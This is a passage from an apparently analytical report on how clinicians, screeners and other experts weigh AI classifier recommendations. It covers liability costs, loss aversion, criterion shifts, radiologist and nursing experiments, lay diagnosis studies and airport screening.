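A higher Δ_FA raises the threshold after a "safe" output, so the expert makes fewer cautious overrides. A higher Δ_miss lowers the threshold after an alarm, so the expert dismisses fewer alarms. In both cases the expert follows the classifier more often and relies less on their own evidence. As the added costs grow without limit, the expert departs from a recommendation only when certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the designer's expected cost never falls as Δ_FA or Δ_miss rises, and that in some settings the designer would do better to give no recommendation. Without the added costs, a recommendation can't make an expert who understands it worse off.

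One source of the added costs is psychological. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess set the reference point at the result of following the recommendation. A loss relative to that point counts λ times as much as an equal gain, so Δ_FA = (λ − 1) × C_FA and Δ_miss = (λ − 1) × C_miss.

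With λ = 2 and the pipeline's costs, Δ_FA is 1 and Δ_miss is 20. The threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1% after a "safe" output and falls to 2.4% after an alarm. To override "safe", the controller now needs evidence that is 44 times as likely with a leak as without one, instead of 22 times. To dismiss an alarm, the controller needs evidence that is 7.3 times as likely without a leak as with one, instead of 3.7 times. Loss aversion alone therefore doubles the required ratio for both overrides, even though Δ_miss is 20 times Δ_FA.

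Institutions punish the two errors more unequally. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have trouble with an insurer but is unlikely to face a public outcry or a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny because the mistake stays hidden. A pipeline controller is less protected, since an inspection crew that finds no leak exposes the false alarm. If institutions punish misses most heavily when they follow a dismissed alarm, Δ_miss is large and Δ_FA is near zero. Experts then comply strongly with alarms but treat "safe" outputs as they would have anyway.

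### More or fewer overrides of "safe"

With the basic costs held fixed, nothing in this model makes an expert override "safe" more often. Extra overrides come from a private cost ratio that is already too high, a case McLaughlin and Spiess mention as an extension. For example, the controller who bears 10 units for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm has a threshold, in odds, of (0.1 + Δ_FA) / 10 after a "safe" output. This equals the social threshold of 1/20 when Δ_FA is 0.4.

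If needlessly shutting the line down against a "safe" output adds less than 0.4 units of blame, the controller overrides more often than the social costs justify, and if it adds more, less often. At exactly 0.4, the two distortions cancel out and the controller handles "safe" outputs correctly. The controller will still dismiss too few alarms, because a high private ratio and a high Δ_miss both discourage dismissals.

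A "safe" output can also protect an expert who misses a hazard. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees. If this protection reduced the controller's cost of a miss from 10 units to less than 2, the controller would override "safe" too rarely, even if false alarms carried no added cost.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that when experts are too reluctant to dismiss alarms, the designer should issue fewer of them, provided the added costs are small and some regularity conditions hold. Suppose the designer raises the operating threshold until the pipeline classifier catches 80% of leaks instead of 90%, with the same d′. The classifier then labels 40 leaks "safe", one for every 235 correct "safe" outputs. At a cost ratio of 20, an override now requires evidence only 12 times as likely with a leak as without one, instead of 22 times.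 The number of overrides should rise even though nobody has become more cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider withholding the recommendation in borderline cases.

Showing a probability instead of a label doesn't necessarily remove the problem, since a doctor may read a high score as a recommendation to test. In one version of the model, the added cost of a miss grows with the displayed probability, so a miss after a score of 90% brings more blame than a miss after a score of 10%.

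Another version adds a fixed cost, such as paperwork, to every departure from the recommendation, whether or not it leads to an error. If dismissing an alarm requires a report that costs the expert as much as a false alarm would, the expert never dismisses one, even when certain that it is false. A short form could be enough to have this effect on the controller who bears only 0.1 units of the cost of a false alarm.

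### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment directly relevant to Δ_miss. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who published it in NEJM AI, asked more than 1,300 laypeople to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned about its error rates.

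In the brain-bleed case, the results included the following:

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate for negative results | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake, missing the bleed, in every row. A verdict for the patient was about one and a half times as likely when the radiologist overrode a correct alarm as when the AI also missed the bleed. If the risk of losing in court were the only cost of a miss, Δ_miss would be about half of C_miss. The pipeline controller would then need evidence 5.5 times as likely in a harmless case as in a harmful one to dismiss an alarm, instead of 3.7 times.

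The experiment gives weaker evidence that agreement with the AI protects a radiologist. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, even if each of the five groups had a fifth of all the participants. The drop to a third is clearer, and it occurred in the group that learned the false omission rate, which is the share of negative outputs that are wrong (0.23% for the pipeline classifier). Bernstein explains the drop by saying that people tend to think of AI as infallible and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes errors. That explanation fits a radiologist who contradicted the AI better than one who agreed with it. Jurors may instead have concluded from the low error rate that the radiologist had good reason to accept the output.

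None of this gives a radiologist a reason to override "safe" more often than they would have raised the alarm without AI. If anything, a miss was less risky in court when the AI had missed the same thing. But every radiologist in the experiment had missed something, and none was sued over a false alarm, so the results provide no estimate of Δ_FA.

The same group then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alarm for a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both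 before and after seeing the output, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

The extra reading changed nothing for the patient, but it removed most of the added blame. Blame may have fallen because the radiologist looked twice or because they formed an independent opinion first, but the study design can't show which. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality, as it does when it wrongly outputs "safe".

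In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because others will use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. Agreeing may protect the radiologist, but patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs. Baird is predicting how radiologists will behave, whereas the experiments measured jurors' judgments. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, so a mock verdict is only a rough guide to the consequences of a miss for a radiologist.

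### The legal power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems can override them. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends on what it is for, not on its output in a particular case. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or to decide not to use the system. This applies to alarms as well as "safe" outputs.

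The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it has no similar clause about overriding the system too often. Its requirements that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output correctly could help with both mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, it is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design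 changes significantly afterwards. A leak classifier that a company installs in 2026 could therefore run for years without being subject to these duties.

A right to override the classifier doesn't change Δ_FA or Δ_miss. Under Article 14, a radiologist could dismiss an alarm, but a jury could still hold the dismissal against them.

### Why people shift their criterion too little

So far, we have assumed that experts set their thresholds at the exact level their costs justify, whether those costs are private or social. In experiments, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction when the costs change, but not far enough.

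Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested this with a simulated security patrol. In the first experiment, 112 students studied 70 computer-generated "suspicious" people for two seconds each, then tried to pick them out from strangers. The figures looked so alike that the students' average d′ was only 0.13. On one patrol, calling someone suspicious led to questioning and a search, and the instructions stressed not missing suspicious people. On the other, it led to a violent pursuit, and the instructions stressed not accusing innocent people.

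Students had so little evidence that the obvious solution was to give the same answer every time, which would have avoided every critical error. Yet those who received no feedback missed 31% of the suspicious people on the first patrol and accused 39% of the innocent people on the second.

Feedback after each answer raised the miss rate by about 10 percentage points, even though it included reminders not to miss anyone suspicious. Kantner and colleagues think the students learned from the feedback that only 30% of the people were suspicious, and began to answer "innocent" more often to be right more often. When the researchers raised the share to 50% in a second experiment, feedback reduced the misses. In monitoring, hazards are much rarer than 30%, so a controller who learns from experience that almost every trace is harmless, and who likes to be right, may become less cautious than the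 costs justify.

The second experiment, with 234 students, also included a task with real money. Students earned 10 cents for each correct answer. In the blocks that called for caution, they lost 20 cents for a miss and nothing for a false alarm. An error also forfeited the 10 cents for a correct answer, so a miss cost 30 cents and a false alarm 10, a cost ratio of 3. A student who always answered that they had seen the person before would have earned about 5 cents per trial. Without feedback, students still missed 28–29% of the people they had seen, and earned roughly half as much. With feedback, they missed about 20%. Because these misses lost them money, it is unlikely that students were just bored with giving the same answer.

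In a third experiment, 91 students did one of their two patrols without having studied anyone. The researchers told them that the equipment had failed and that nothing about a person's appearance was informative. Critical error rates still averaged at least 24%. Some students said afterwards that they had used appearance anyway because they had nothing else to go on. Kantner and colleagues conclude that people would rather try to judge each case, even on worthless evidence, than follow a rule that ignores it. Sixteen of the 91 eliminated at least one kind of critical error on this patrol, so the rule wasn't too hard to find.

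In *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, Layher, Dixit and Miller tested whether such differences between people last. In each of two experiments, 39 people took face-recognition tests on ten days over six weeks. The first experiment used payoffs that penalised misses in some blocks and false alarms in others, with a cost ratio of 3. In the second, previously seen faces made up either 75% or 25% of the test. In the bell-curve model, both changes move the best criterion the same distance from neutral, ln(3)/d′ in each direction.

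In the first experiment, d′ was 0.87 for faces that participants had studied five times, so the two best criteria were about 2.5 apart. Participants' own criteria were on average 1.98 apart, 78% of the best distance. In the second experiment, where pay didn't depend on performance, participants' criteria were 1.35 apart, 52% of the best distance of 2.6. Layher and colleagues suggest that money motivated some people to shift their criteria further.

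People varied widely around the average in how far they shifted their criteria, and these differences were stable. Some people made large shifts in every session, while others hardly shifted at all, even by the tenth. The median correlation between one session's shift and the next was 0.75 in the first experiment and 0.83 in the second. How far people shifted was not consistently related to how cautious they were when neither error carried a penalty. In later experiments, people who shifted too little still set extreme criteria for reporting high confidence, which suggests they were unwilling rather than unable to shift further.

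These participants were mostly students, and their errors cost cents. But professionals can adjust just as little. Ten of the 31 airport screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' test barely changed their behaviour when told to be more cautious.

When misses are costly, experts who work with a classifier and shift their criterion too little can raise either too few or too many alarms, depending on the cost ratio. After a "safe" output from the pipeline classifier, the best criterion is neutral at a cost ratio of 441. An expert who stays too close to neutral makes too few cautious overrides above that ratio and too many below it, because the best criterion below it is much higher than the one they are willing to adopt.

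The effect can be large. All four experts in the following table have a d′ of 2, and the costs are social costs at a ratio of 20. The last expert moves the criterion only half as far from neutral as they should after each output.

| Expert | "Safe" outputs overridden | Leaks caught by overriding | Alarms dismissed | Leaks missed by dismissing | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimises social cost | 54 | 6 | 630 | 9 | 865 |
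| Has a private cost ratio of 100 | 370 | 12 | 320 | 1 | 1,205 |
| Weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) | 21 | 4 | 500 | 4 | 915 |
| Shifts the criterion halfway | 350 | 12 | 750 | 17 | 1,080 |

The expert who fears blame and the expert who shifts halfway override almost the same number of "safe" outputs and catch the same number of leaks by doing so. An observer can tell them apart by how they handle alarms, because the expert who fears blame dismisses too few and the other dismisses too many. Lowering the private cost of a miss would help the first expert but could make the second dismiss even more real alarms.

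## Experiments with clinicians

If experts favour the high-risk class whatever the classifier's output, we would expect a doctor to worry more when an AI gives a high probability of disease, but to ignore a low one. Researchers can test this by comparing a doctor's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues did so as part of an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system.

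The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray to compute a probability for each chest condition on a list. Radiologists normally also have a clinical history, which here meant the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues varied access to the history and to the AI's predictions separately, so a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the history, with the predictions, or with both. The AI displayed no "safe" label, so the closest thing to a cautious override is a radiologist's recommendation to follow up a patient when the AI's probability was low.

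The main results concern two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Five experienced chest specialists from another hospital read every case with its history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. By this standard, the conditions were present in 14.7% of cases. The panel's verdict is an opinion, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

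Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. Data from the last two groups show how a prediction changes a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

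When judged against the panel's assessments, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with a condition from those without it. This lead depends partly on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the consensus of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. The consensus standard favours radiologists who read cases the way the other participants do.

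Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Yet the radiologists' probabilities came no closer to the panel's verdict on average, whereas seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition close to zero, but did harm when they were in the middle of the range.

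### The cost ratio behind follow-up decisions

The radiologists gave each probability on a slider. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Together, the two answers imply a cost ratio, as do the choices of a controller who raises the alarm at 5% but not at 2%.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of a follow-up recommendation to the odds the radiologist reported. The threshold formula implies that the odds at which follow-up was as likely as not equal 1 divided by the cost ratio. For the median radiologist these odds were 0.49, so that radiologist recommended follow-up when the probability was above about 33% and treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. This cost ratio of 2 is far below the 20 in the pipeline example. The middle half of the estimated cost ratios ran from 0.8 to 3.7,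 so more than a quarter of them imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

Across all the conditions on the list, including those for which the AI gave no prediction, the median cost ratio was only 0.66, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%. The list includes support devices such as tubes and implants, which a radiologist can be certain are present without seeing any need for treatment. A follow-up decision depends on both how likely and how serious a finding is, but the formula attributes all of this to the costs of errors. The low ratio therefore does not mean that radiologists were indifferent to missed disease.

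Caution can also raise the probabilities that radiologists report. If a radiologist reports 40% when the evidence supports 20%, and then recommends follow-up, their threshold for follow-up appears higher than it really is. The participants' probabilities for the two main conditions averaged 23%, while the panel found one in 14.7% of cases. They recommended follow-up in 31% of readings, about twice as often as the panel found a condition.

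The radiologists' decisions agreed with the panel's verdict 73% of the time. Combining these figures gives a hit rate of roughly 64% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 25%. Only about 30% of the follow-ups were for a condition that the panel had found. Borderline follow-ups must have been less likely than average to be justified, so the true threshold was probably well below 30% and the effective cost ratio above 2.3. On this evidence, the radiologists were more cautious than the median ratio of 2 suggests, although they still missed about a third of the conditions.

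The participants seem more likely to have inflated their probabilities by mistake than on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance of a $120 bonus, under a rule that paid best for honest estimates. Those participants' probabilities were no closer to the panel's verdict than anyone else's. If the inflation had been deliberate, it should have shrunk when it began to reduce their expected earnings.

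### The max rule

Under the "max rule", a radiologist reports the larger of their own probability and the AI's, which would make them cautious whatever the AI predicts. Someone who starts at 30% stays there if the AI predicts 5% and moves to 60% if it predicts 60%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that fear of a lawsuit might motivate this by making radiologists reluctant to rule out a condition.

The rule fails on cases where the AI was confident that a condition was absent. In those cases, radiologists lowered their probabilities on average and came closer to the panel's verdict. A rule that allows only upward revisions cannot produce this result, so it also counts against less extreme versions, such as one in which a radiologist moves only part of the way towards a higher prediction.

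Although the max rule fails, radiologists could still revise upwards more readily than downwards. One check by Agarwal and colleagues bears on this. They fitted a more flexible model in which the effect of the AI's evidence could vary with its strength and direction. The resulting boundary between follow-up and no follow-up stayed close to the one from a model that treats evidence for and against disease alike, whereas a large asymmetry should have bent it.

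### Why uncertain predictions raised concern

When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists reported higher probabilities than they did without it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correlation neglect, combined with too little weight on the AI's evidence. The increase also looks like caution, but neither error is related to the costs of a miss.

Their model starts from the AI's likelihood ratio, which here is the odds of disease given the AI's prediction divided by the odds at the base rate. It combines this with the odds the radiologist would report without the AI:

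odds with the AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

Both exponents would be 1 for someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence. The exponent of 0.26 means the AI's evidence had only about a quarter of its proper weight on this scale.

The following examples apply the formula at a base rate of 15%, on the assumption that the AI's percentages match the true frequencies. The last column uses the median radiologist's threshold of 33%.

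| Radiologist's own estimate | AI's prediction | Estimate with the AI | Follow-up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 5% | 34% | Yes |
| 10% | 80% | 25% | No |
| 40% | 30% | 47% | Yes |

Giving the AI too little weight produces both cautious overrides and dismissed alarms. In the first row, the radiologist recommends follow-up despite a reassuring prediction. Giving the AI's evidence full weight would have lowered the estimate to 17%, and the radiologist would have recommended none. In the second row, the radiologist dismisses an alarming prediction, although full weight would have given an estimate of 72%. Both full-weight estimates are too extreme because the radiologist and the AI looked at the same image.

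In the third row, the AI's prediction is lower than the radiologist's own estimate, yet the estimate goes up, because 30% is twice the base rate and so on its own is evidence of disease. But the radiologist's estimate of 40% was based on a shadow on the X-ray, and if that shadow were a strong sign of disease, the AI's prediction would normally be high too. A prediction of only 30% suggests that the shadow is a weaker sign than it looked, so the estimate should probably fall.

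A radiologist who neglects the overlap can also lower an estimate that should rise. When an image looks completely clear, an AI prediction of 10% is surprisingly high and should make the radiologist more worried. But 10% is below the base rate, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence becomes less worried. A radiologist who was only being cautious would not make this mistake.

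The model reproduces the rise in reported probabilities for uncertain predictions, whereas a model in which radiologists underweight the AI but allow for the overlap predicts a fall. The max rule can produce the rise but not the downward revisions. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the comparison of average performance but not this part of the analysis, so this part deserves a little less confidence.

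The finding that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own seems solid, but the claim that they trust themselves much more than the AI depends on taking their reported probabilities at face value. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match the panel's verdicts, the exponents became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist, so the AI's evidence had almost the same weight as the radiologist's own. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted best of those compared.

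The cost of these errors was large. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect that neglecting the overlap should have:

- In 25% of readings it should push the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting. There, the AI's predictions brought probabilities 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel's verdict.
- In 52% it should push in the right direction but possibly too far. Probabilities ended up 3.2 points further away.
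- In the other 22% or so it should push in the wrong direction. Probabilities ended up 4.2 points further away.

These effects almost cancel when weighted by their shares, so a good AI can leave average performance unchanged. The researchers estimate that someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have reduced the average error by about 8 points, or roughly a third.

### Predictions that were too low or too high

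Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied which kinds of AI error were most harmful. They reanalysed data from 140 of the same radiologists, so the results aren't independent evidence. They measured errors across 15 conditions as distances from the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI's prediction.

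| Size of the AI's error | AI too low | AI too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 points | 2.5 lower | 0.4 lower |
| 20 to 40 points | 2.7 lower | 2.9 higher |
| 40 to 60 points | 2.1 lower | 5.0 higher |
| 60 to 80 points | 3.6 higher | 7.0 higher |
| Over 80 points | No cases | 16.8 higher |

Predictions that were moderately too low still helped, but predictions that were too high by the same amount did harm. At first, this seems consistent with a cautious radiologist, who would disregard a low prediction and follow a high one.

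But a radiologist who disregarded low predictions would have gained nothing from them, and these radiologists' errors fell by two or three points. A prediction can help a radiologist even when it is too low. Suppose the panel's average is 50%, the AI predicts 20% and the radiologist would have reported 80%. Moving part of the way towards the AI's prediction brings the radiologist closer to the panel, even though the AI is wrong by 30 points. Radiologists whose own probabilities tend to be too high will often benefit in this way.

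The two columns also contain different kinds of patient. An AI prediction can be 40 points too low only if the panel's average was at least 40%, which means the case was doubtful or clearly diseased, whereas it can be 40 points too high when the panel was nearly certain that a condition was absent. Most of the 15 conditions are rare, and a radiologist who would have been confidently right about a healthy patient can only become less accurate by moving towards a high prediction. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI's predictions did harm when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that a condition was absent. The pattern could therefore arise even if radiologists were not being especially cautious.

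The most important predictions for safety are those that were 60 to 80 points too low, because in these cases the AI rated a condition unlikely when the panel thought it likely. Radiologists' errors on these cases grew by 3.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 9.5, so it is unclear from these data whether radiologists resisted the predictions.

Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these results, because the panel's, the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities are all related. When the 15 conditions were taken separately, predictions that were too low did better than ones that were too high for five of them, including an enlarged heart and lung lesions. The other ten showed either no clear trend or no significant differences. Yu and colleagues also could not identify in advance who would benefit, because neither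 years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology nor previous use of AI tools predicted it.

### Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own so badly, it may be better not to show them the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They used the prediction to sort the cases, priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and weighted false positives and false negatives by the radiologists' own cost ratios.

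For airspace opacity, the AI alone should handle nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and should work without the AI's prediction in most of them. When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did, even though its predictions helped them. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and its predictions made their performance worse.

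The best division of cases would reduce the cost of errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case compared with having a radiologist read everything. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best division would instead send a large share of cases to a radiologist with the AI's prediction, and only 21% to the AI alone even if a miss cost $10,000.

Related proposals for selective prediction, in which a classifier withholds its output from clinicians when it is uncertain, rest on similar reasoning. But the numbers don't apply to a pipeline, for which the calculation would have to be redone with a cost ratio of 20. At that ratio, errors by an unsupervised AI on "confidently absent" cases would matter much more. The calculation also treats each condition separately and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. In practice, they would soon notice that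 they were being sent the difficult cases, and might become more cautious.

### Reading without real patients

The advantage of simulated reading over hospital records is that the researchers randomized what each radiologist saw, so they can attribute a change in the radiologist's estimate to the AI's prediction.

The participants seem to have taken the work seriously. Agarwal and colleagues compared the participants' diagnoses with those of the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford, and both groups disagreed with the panel about 19% of the time. This comparison counted every probability above 50% as a diagnosis and left out the follow-up decisions. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the participants were as cautious as radiologists on duty, because two groups can make the same number of errors with different proportions of false alarms and misses.

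The radiologists may not have feared lawsuits, because they knew that the patients were past cases and that a miss could neither harm anyone nor get them sued. Since that fear is the proposed motive for the max rule, the experiment tests whether radiologists have a habit of never revising downwards that persists in a task where they have no reason to fear a lawsuit. It can't show whether the fear would produce such a rule in a hospital.

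False alarms also had no consequences, since no patient had to come back for a second scan and no referring doctor complained about an unnecessary one. With no consequences for either kind of error, it's hard to say whether the measured ratio of 2 is too high or too low. According to the instructions, one doctor usually doesn't make both the diagnosis and the treatment decision, so some of the follow-up answers come from people making a decision they don't usually make. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu avoid these problems by estimating the relative cost of errors from records of real diagnoses, though those records have gaps too.

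### A patient-monitoring test with nursing students

Monitoring patients for deterioration is closer to a pipeline controller's job than reading X-rays is. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested AI support for this kind of work with 12 licensed nurses and 450 nursing students who had varying amounts of clinical training.

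In the experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant remotely assessed ten patients using a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw the AI's percentage prediction that the patient would soon need emergency care, the AI's annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

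More accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even if the annotations didn't support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

These swings make it unlikely that participants were cautious whatever the AI predicted. Someone who rated every patient 9 out of 10 would have performed equally badly with a good prediction and a bad one. But participants might have been cautious more selectively, correcting predictions that understated the danger while following those that overstated it. All the damage would then come from needless concern about stable patients. Ohio State's figures combine the two kinds of error, so they don't show whether participants corrected the AI when it understated the danger.

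The answer would matter a great deal for monitoring, since only the first kind of error leads to a missed emergency. Even a clear answer would need careful interpretation, because a rating of 8 did not send anyone to a patient's bedside, so participants could express concern without taking up anyone's time. Also, only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the results mostly describe people still learning the job.

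### Lay people and the two types of AI error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) separated the two kinds of error, but their participants had no medical expertise. In three experiments, participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more numerous colour determined whether the patient had the disease. A majority of dark cells meant disease for some participants and health for others.

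An AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each sample. It was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, always those with one particular mix of colours. The meaning of the colours differed between participants, so the same mistake about the same picture was a false alarm for some and a missed detection for others. This neatly varies the type of error while keeping the difficulty constant.

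In the first experiment, 175 university students made more errors on these samples when the AI's mistakes were false alarms. Vicente and Matute hadn't expected this. They suspected that people saw a missed disease as the more serious error and so checked a "negative" more carefully than a "positive". They designed the next two experiments partly to test this idea.

The second experiment had 198 participants. Participants who were not warned about AI errors had an error rate on the misleading samples of 35% when the AI's mistakes were false alarms and 24% when they were missed detections. For those who were warned, the rates were 15% and 19%. Overall, the type of AI error made no significant difference (p = 0.27).

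In the third experiment, with 243 participants, errors were again somewhat more common in the false-alarm version, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The analysis included a group who worked without the AI, and Vicente and Matute found no sign that the difference varied between groups. If the difference is real, it may come from a slight general preference for answering "positive" rather than from a response to the AI.

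There is no robust evidence that lay participants treated the two kinds of AI error differently. They may have done so to a small degree, since both experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably. But they clearly did not always choose the high-risk class regardless of the AI's output. In the second experiment, unwarned participants accepted a wrong "negative" about a quarter of the time, even though a cautious override would have been correct and they had the evidence for it in front of them. The task was so easy that people who worked without the AI in the third experiment misclassified only 4% of samples with the same mix of colours.

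Vicente and Matute suggest that their participants may not have regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm. Doctors typically weigh the two differently, but the participants were lay people judging an imaginary disease. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't ask participants how serious they thought each error was.

The ease of the task is another possible reason. Someone who can see that most of the cells are dark has little doubt about the answer, so they would make the same choice at almost any cost ratio. On this account, people who accepted a wrong recommendation did so because they trusted the AI over what they saw or had stopped looking closely, not because of the relative cost of errors. In all three experiments, people who accepted more wrong recommendations also reported more trust in medical AI.

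Information about the AI's errors changed behaviour more clearly than the type of error did, though not in every experiment. In the first experiment, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading samples in the assisted phase, while those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%. A general warning also reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made little difference while the AI was on, with an error rate of 32% with the warning and 35% without it.

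Vicente and Matute propose that future experiments give misses and false alarms different costs or incentives. Such an experiment could show whether people resist a wrong "negative" more strongly when misses are penalized more heavily, provided the task is hard enough to leave them in doubt.

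## Experiments with security screeners, inspectors and control-room operators

Airport screeners already know that a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. A missed bomb could bring down an aircraft, whereas a false alarm means that a colleague opens a harmless bag or tests it for traces of explosives. If any experts chose the high-risk class regardless of the classifier's output, screeners should be among them. In four experiments, professional screeners worked with a simulated classifier. The researchers never stated or varied the costs of errors, so any caution had to come from the screeners' training and experience.

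### Ignored alarms on explosives

Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage draw a red frame on the X-ray image around anything that might be explosive. In most countries a framed bag goes straight to a secondary search, but some countries let the screener study the image and dismiss the alarm. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested how 122 screeners use this discretion. The screeners searched images of bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, with the help of one of three simulated systems. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre that ran the study, gives these figures:

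| System | Explosives framed | Harmless bags framed | Positive predictive value | Alarms that screeners acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to those in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

People who experience many false alarms may start to ignore true ones too, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect was strong among screeners whose system framed 20% of harmless bags. They ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless organic mass. They found fewer of these explosives than the system would have found alone.

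Screeners acted on about the same share of alarms as were true, but they dismissed many true alarms and followed some false ones. The last two columns of the table don't show this, because a screener who could see every explosive would act on the same share by following only the true alarms. The screeners didn't dismiss alarms at random, since they followed true alarms more often than false ones. Their dismissals also limited searches of harmless bags, since screeners with the 20% system sent about as few of these bags to be searched as screeners with the 5% systems.

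A screener who always chose the high-risk class would have acted on every alarm, however few of them were true. Even a mildly cautious screener should have acted on alarms for explosives they couldn't make out. Three in ten alarms were true, so a screener with no other evidence should have sent the bag to be searched if missing a bomb is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless search. Few screeners are likely to put the ratio lower than that. More likely, they took not seeing an explosive as strong evidence that there was none, although bare explosives are hard to see.

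Alarms were true more often in the experiment than they are at airports. For the first system to have a positive predictive value of 0.3, about 9% of the images must have contained explosives. At checkpoints, 1–2% of images do, and nearly all of those are tests. At that rate, the same system would have a positive predictive value of only 0.04–0.08. If screeners at work also act on about as many alarms as are true, they dismiss almost all alarms. The experiment didn't test values that low, and screeners might behave differently with a system that graded its alarms by how likely they are to be true.

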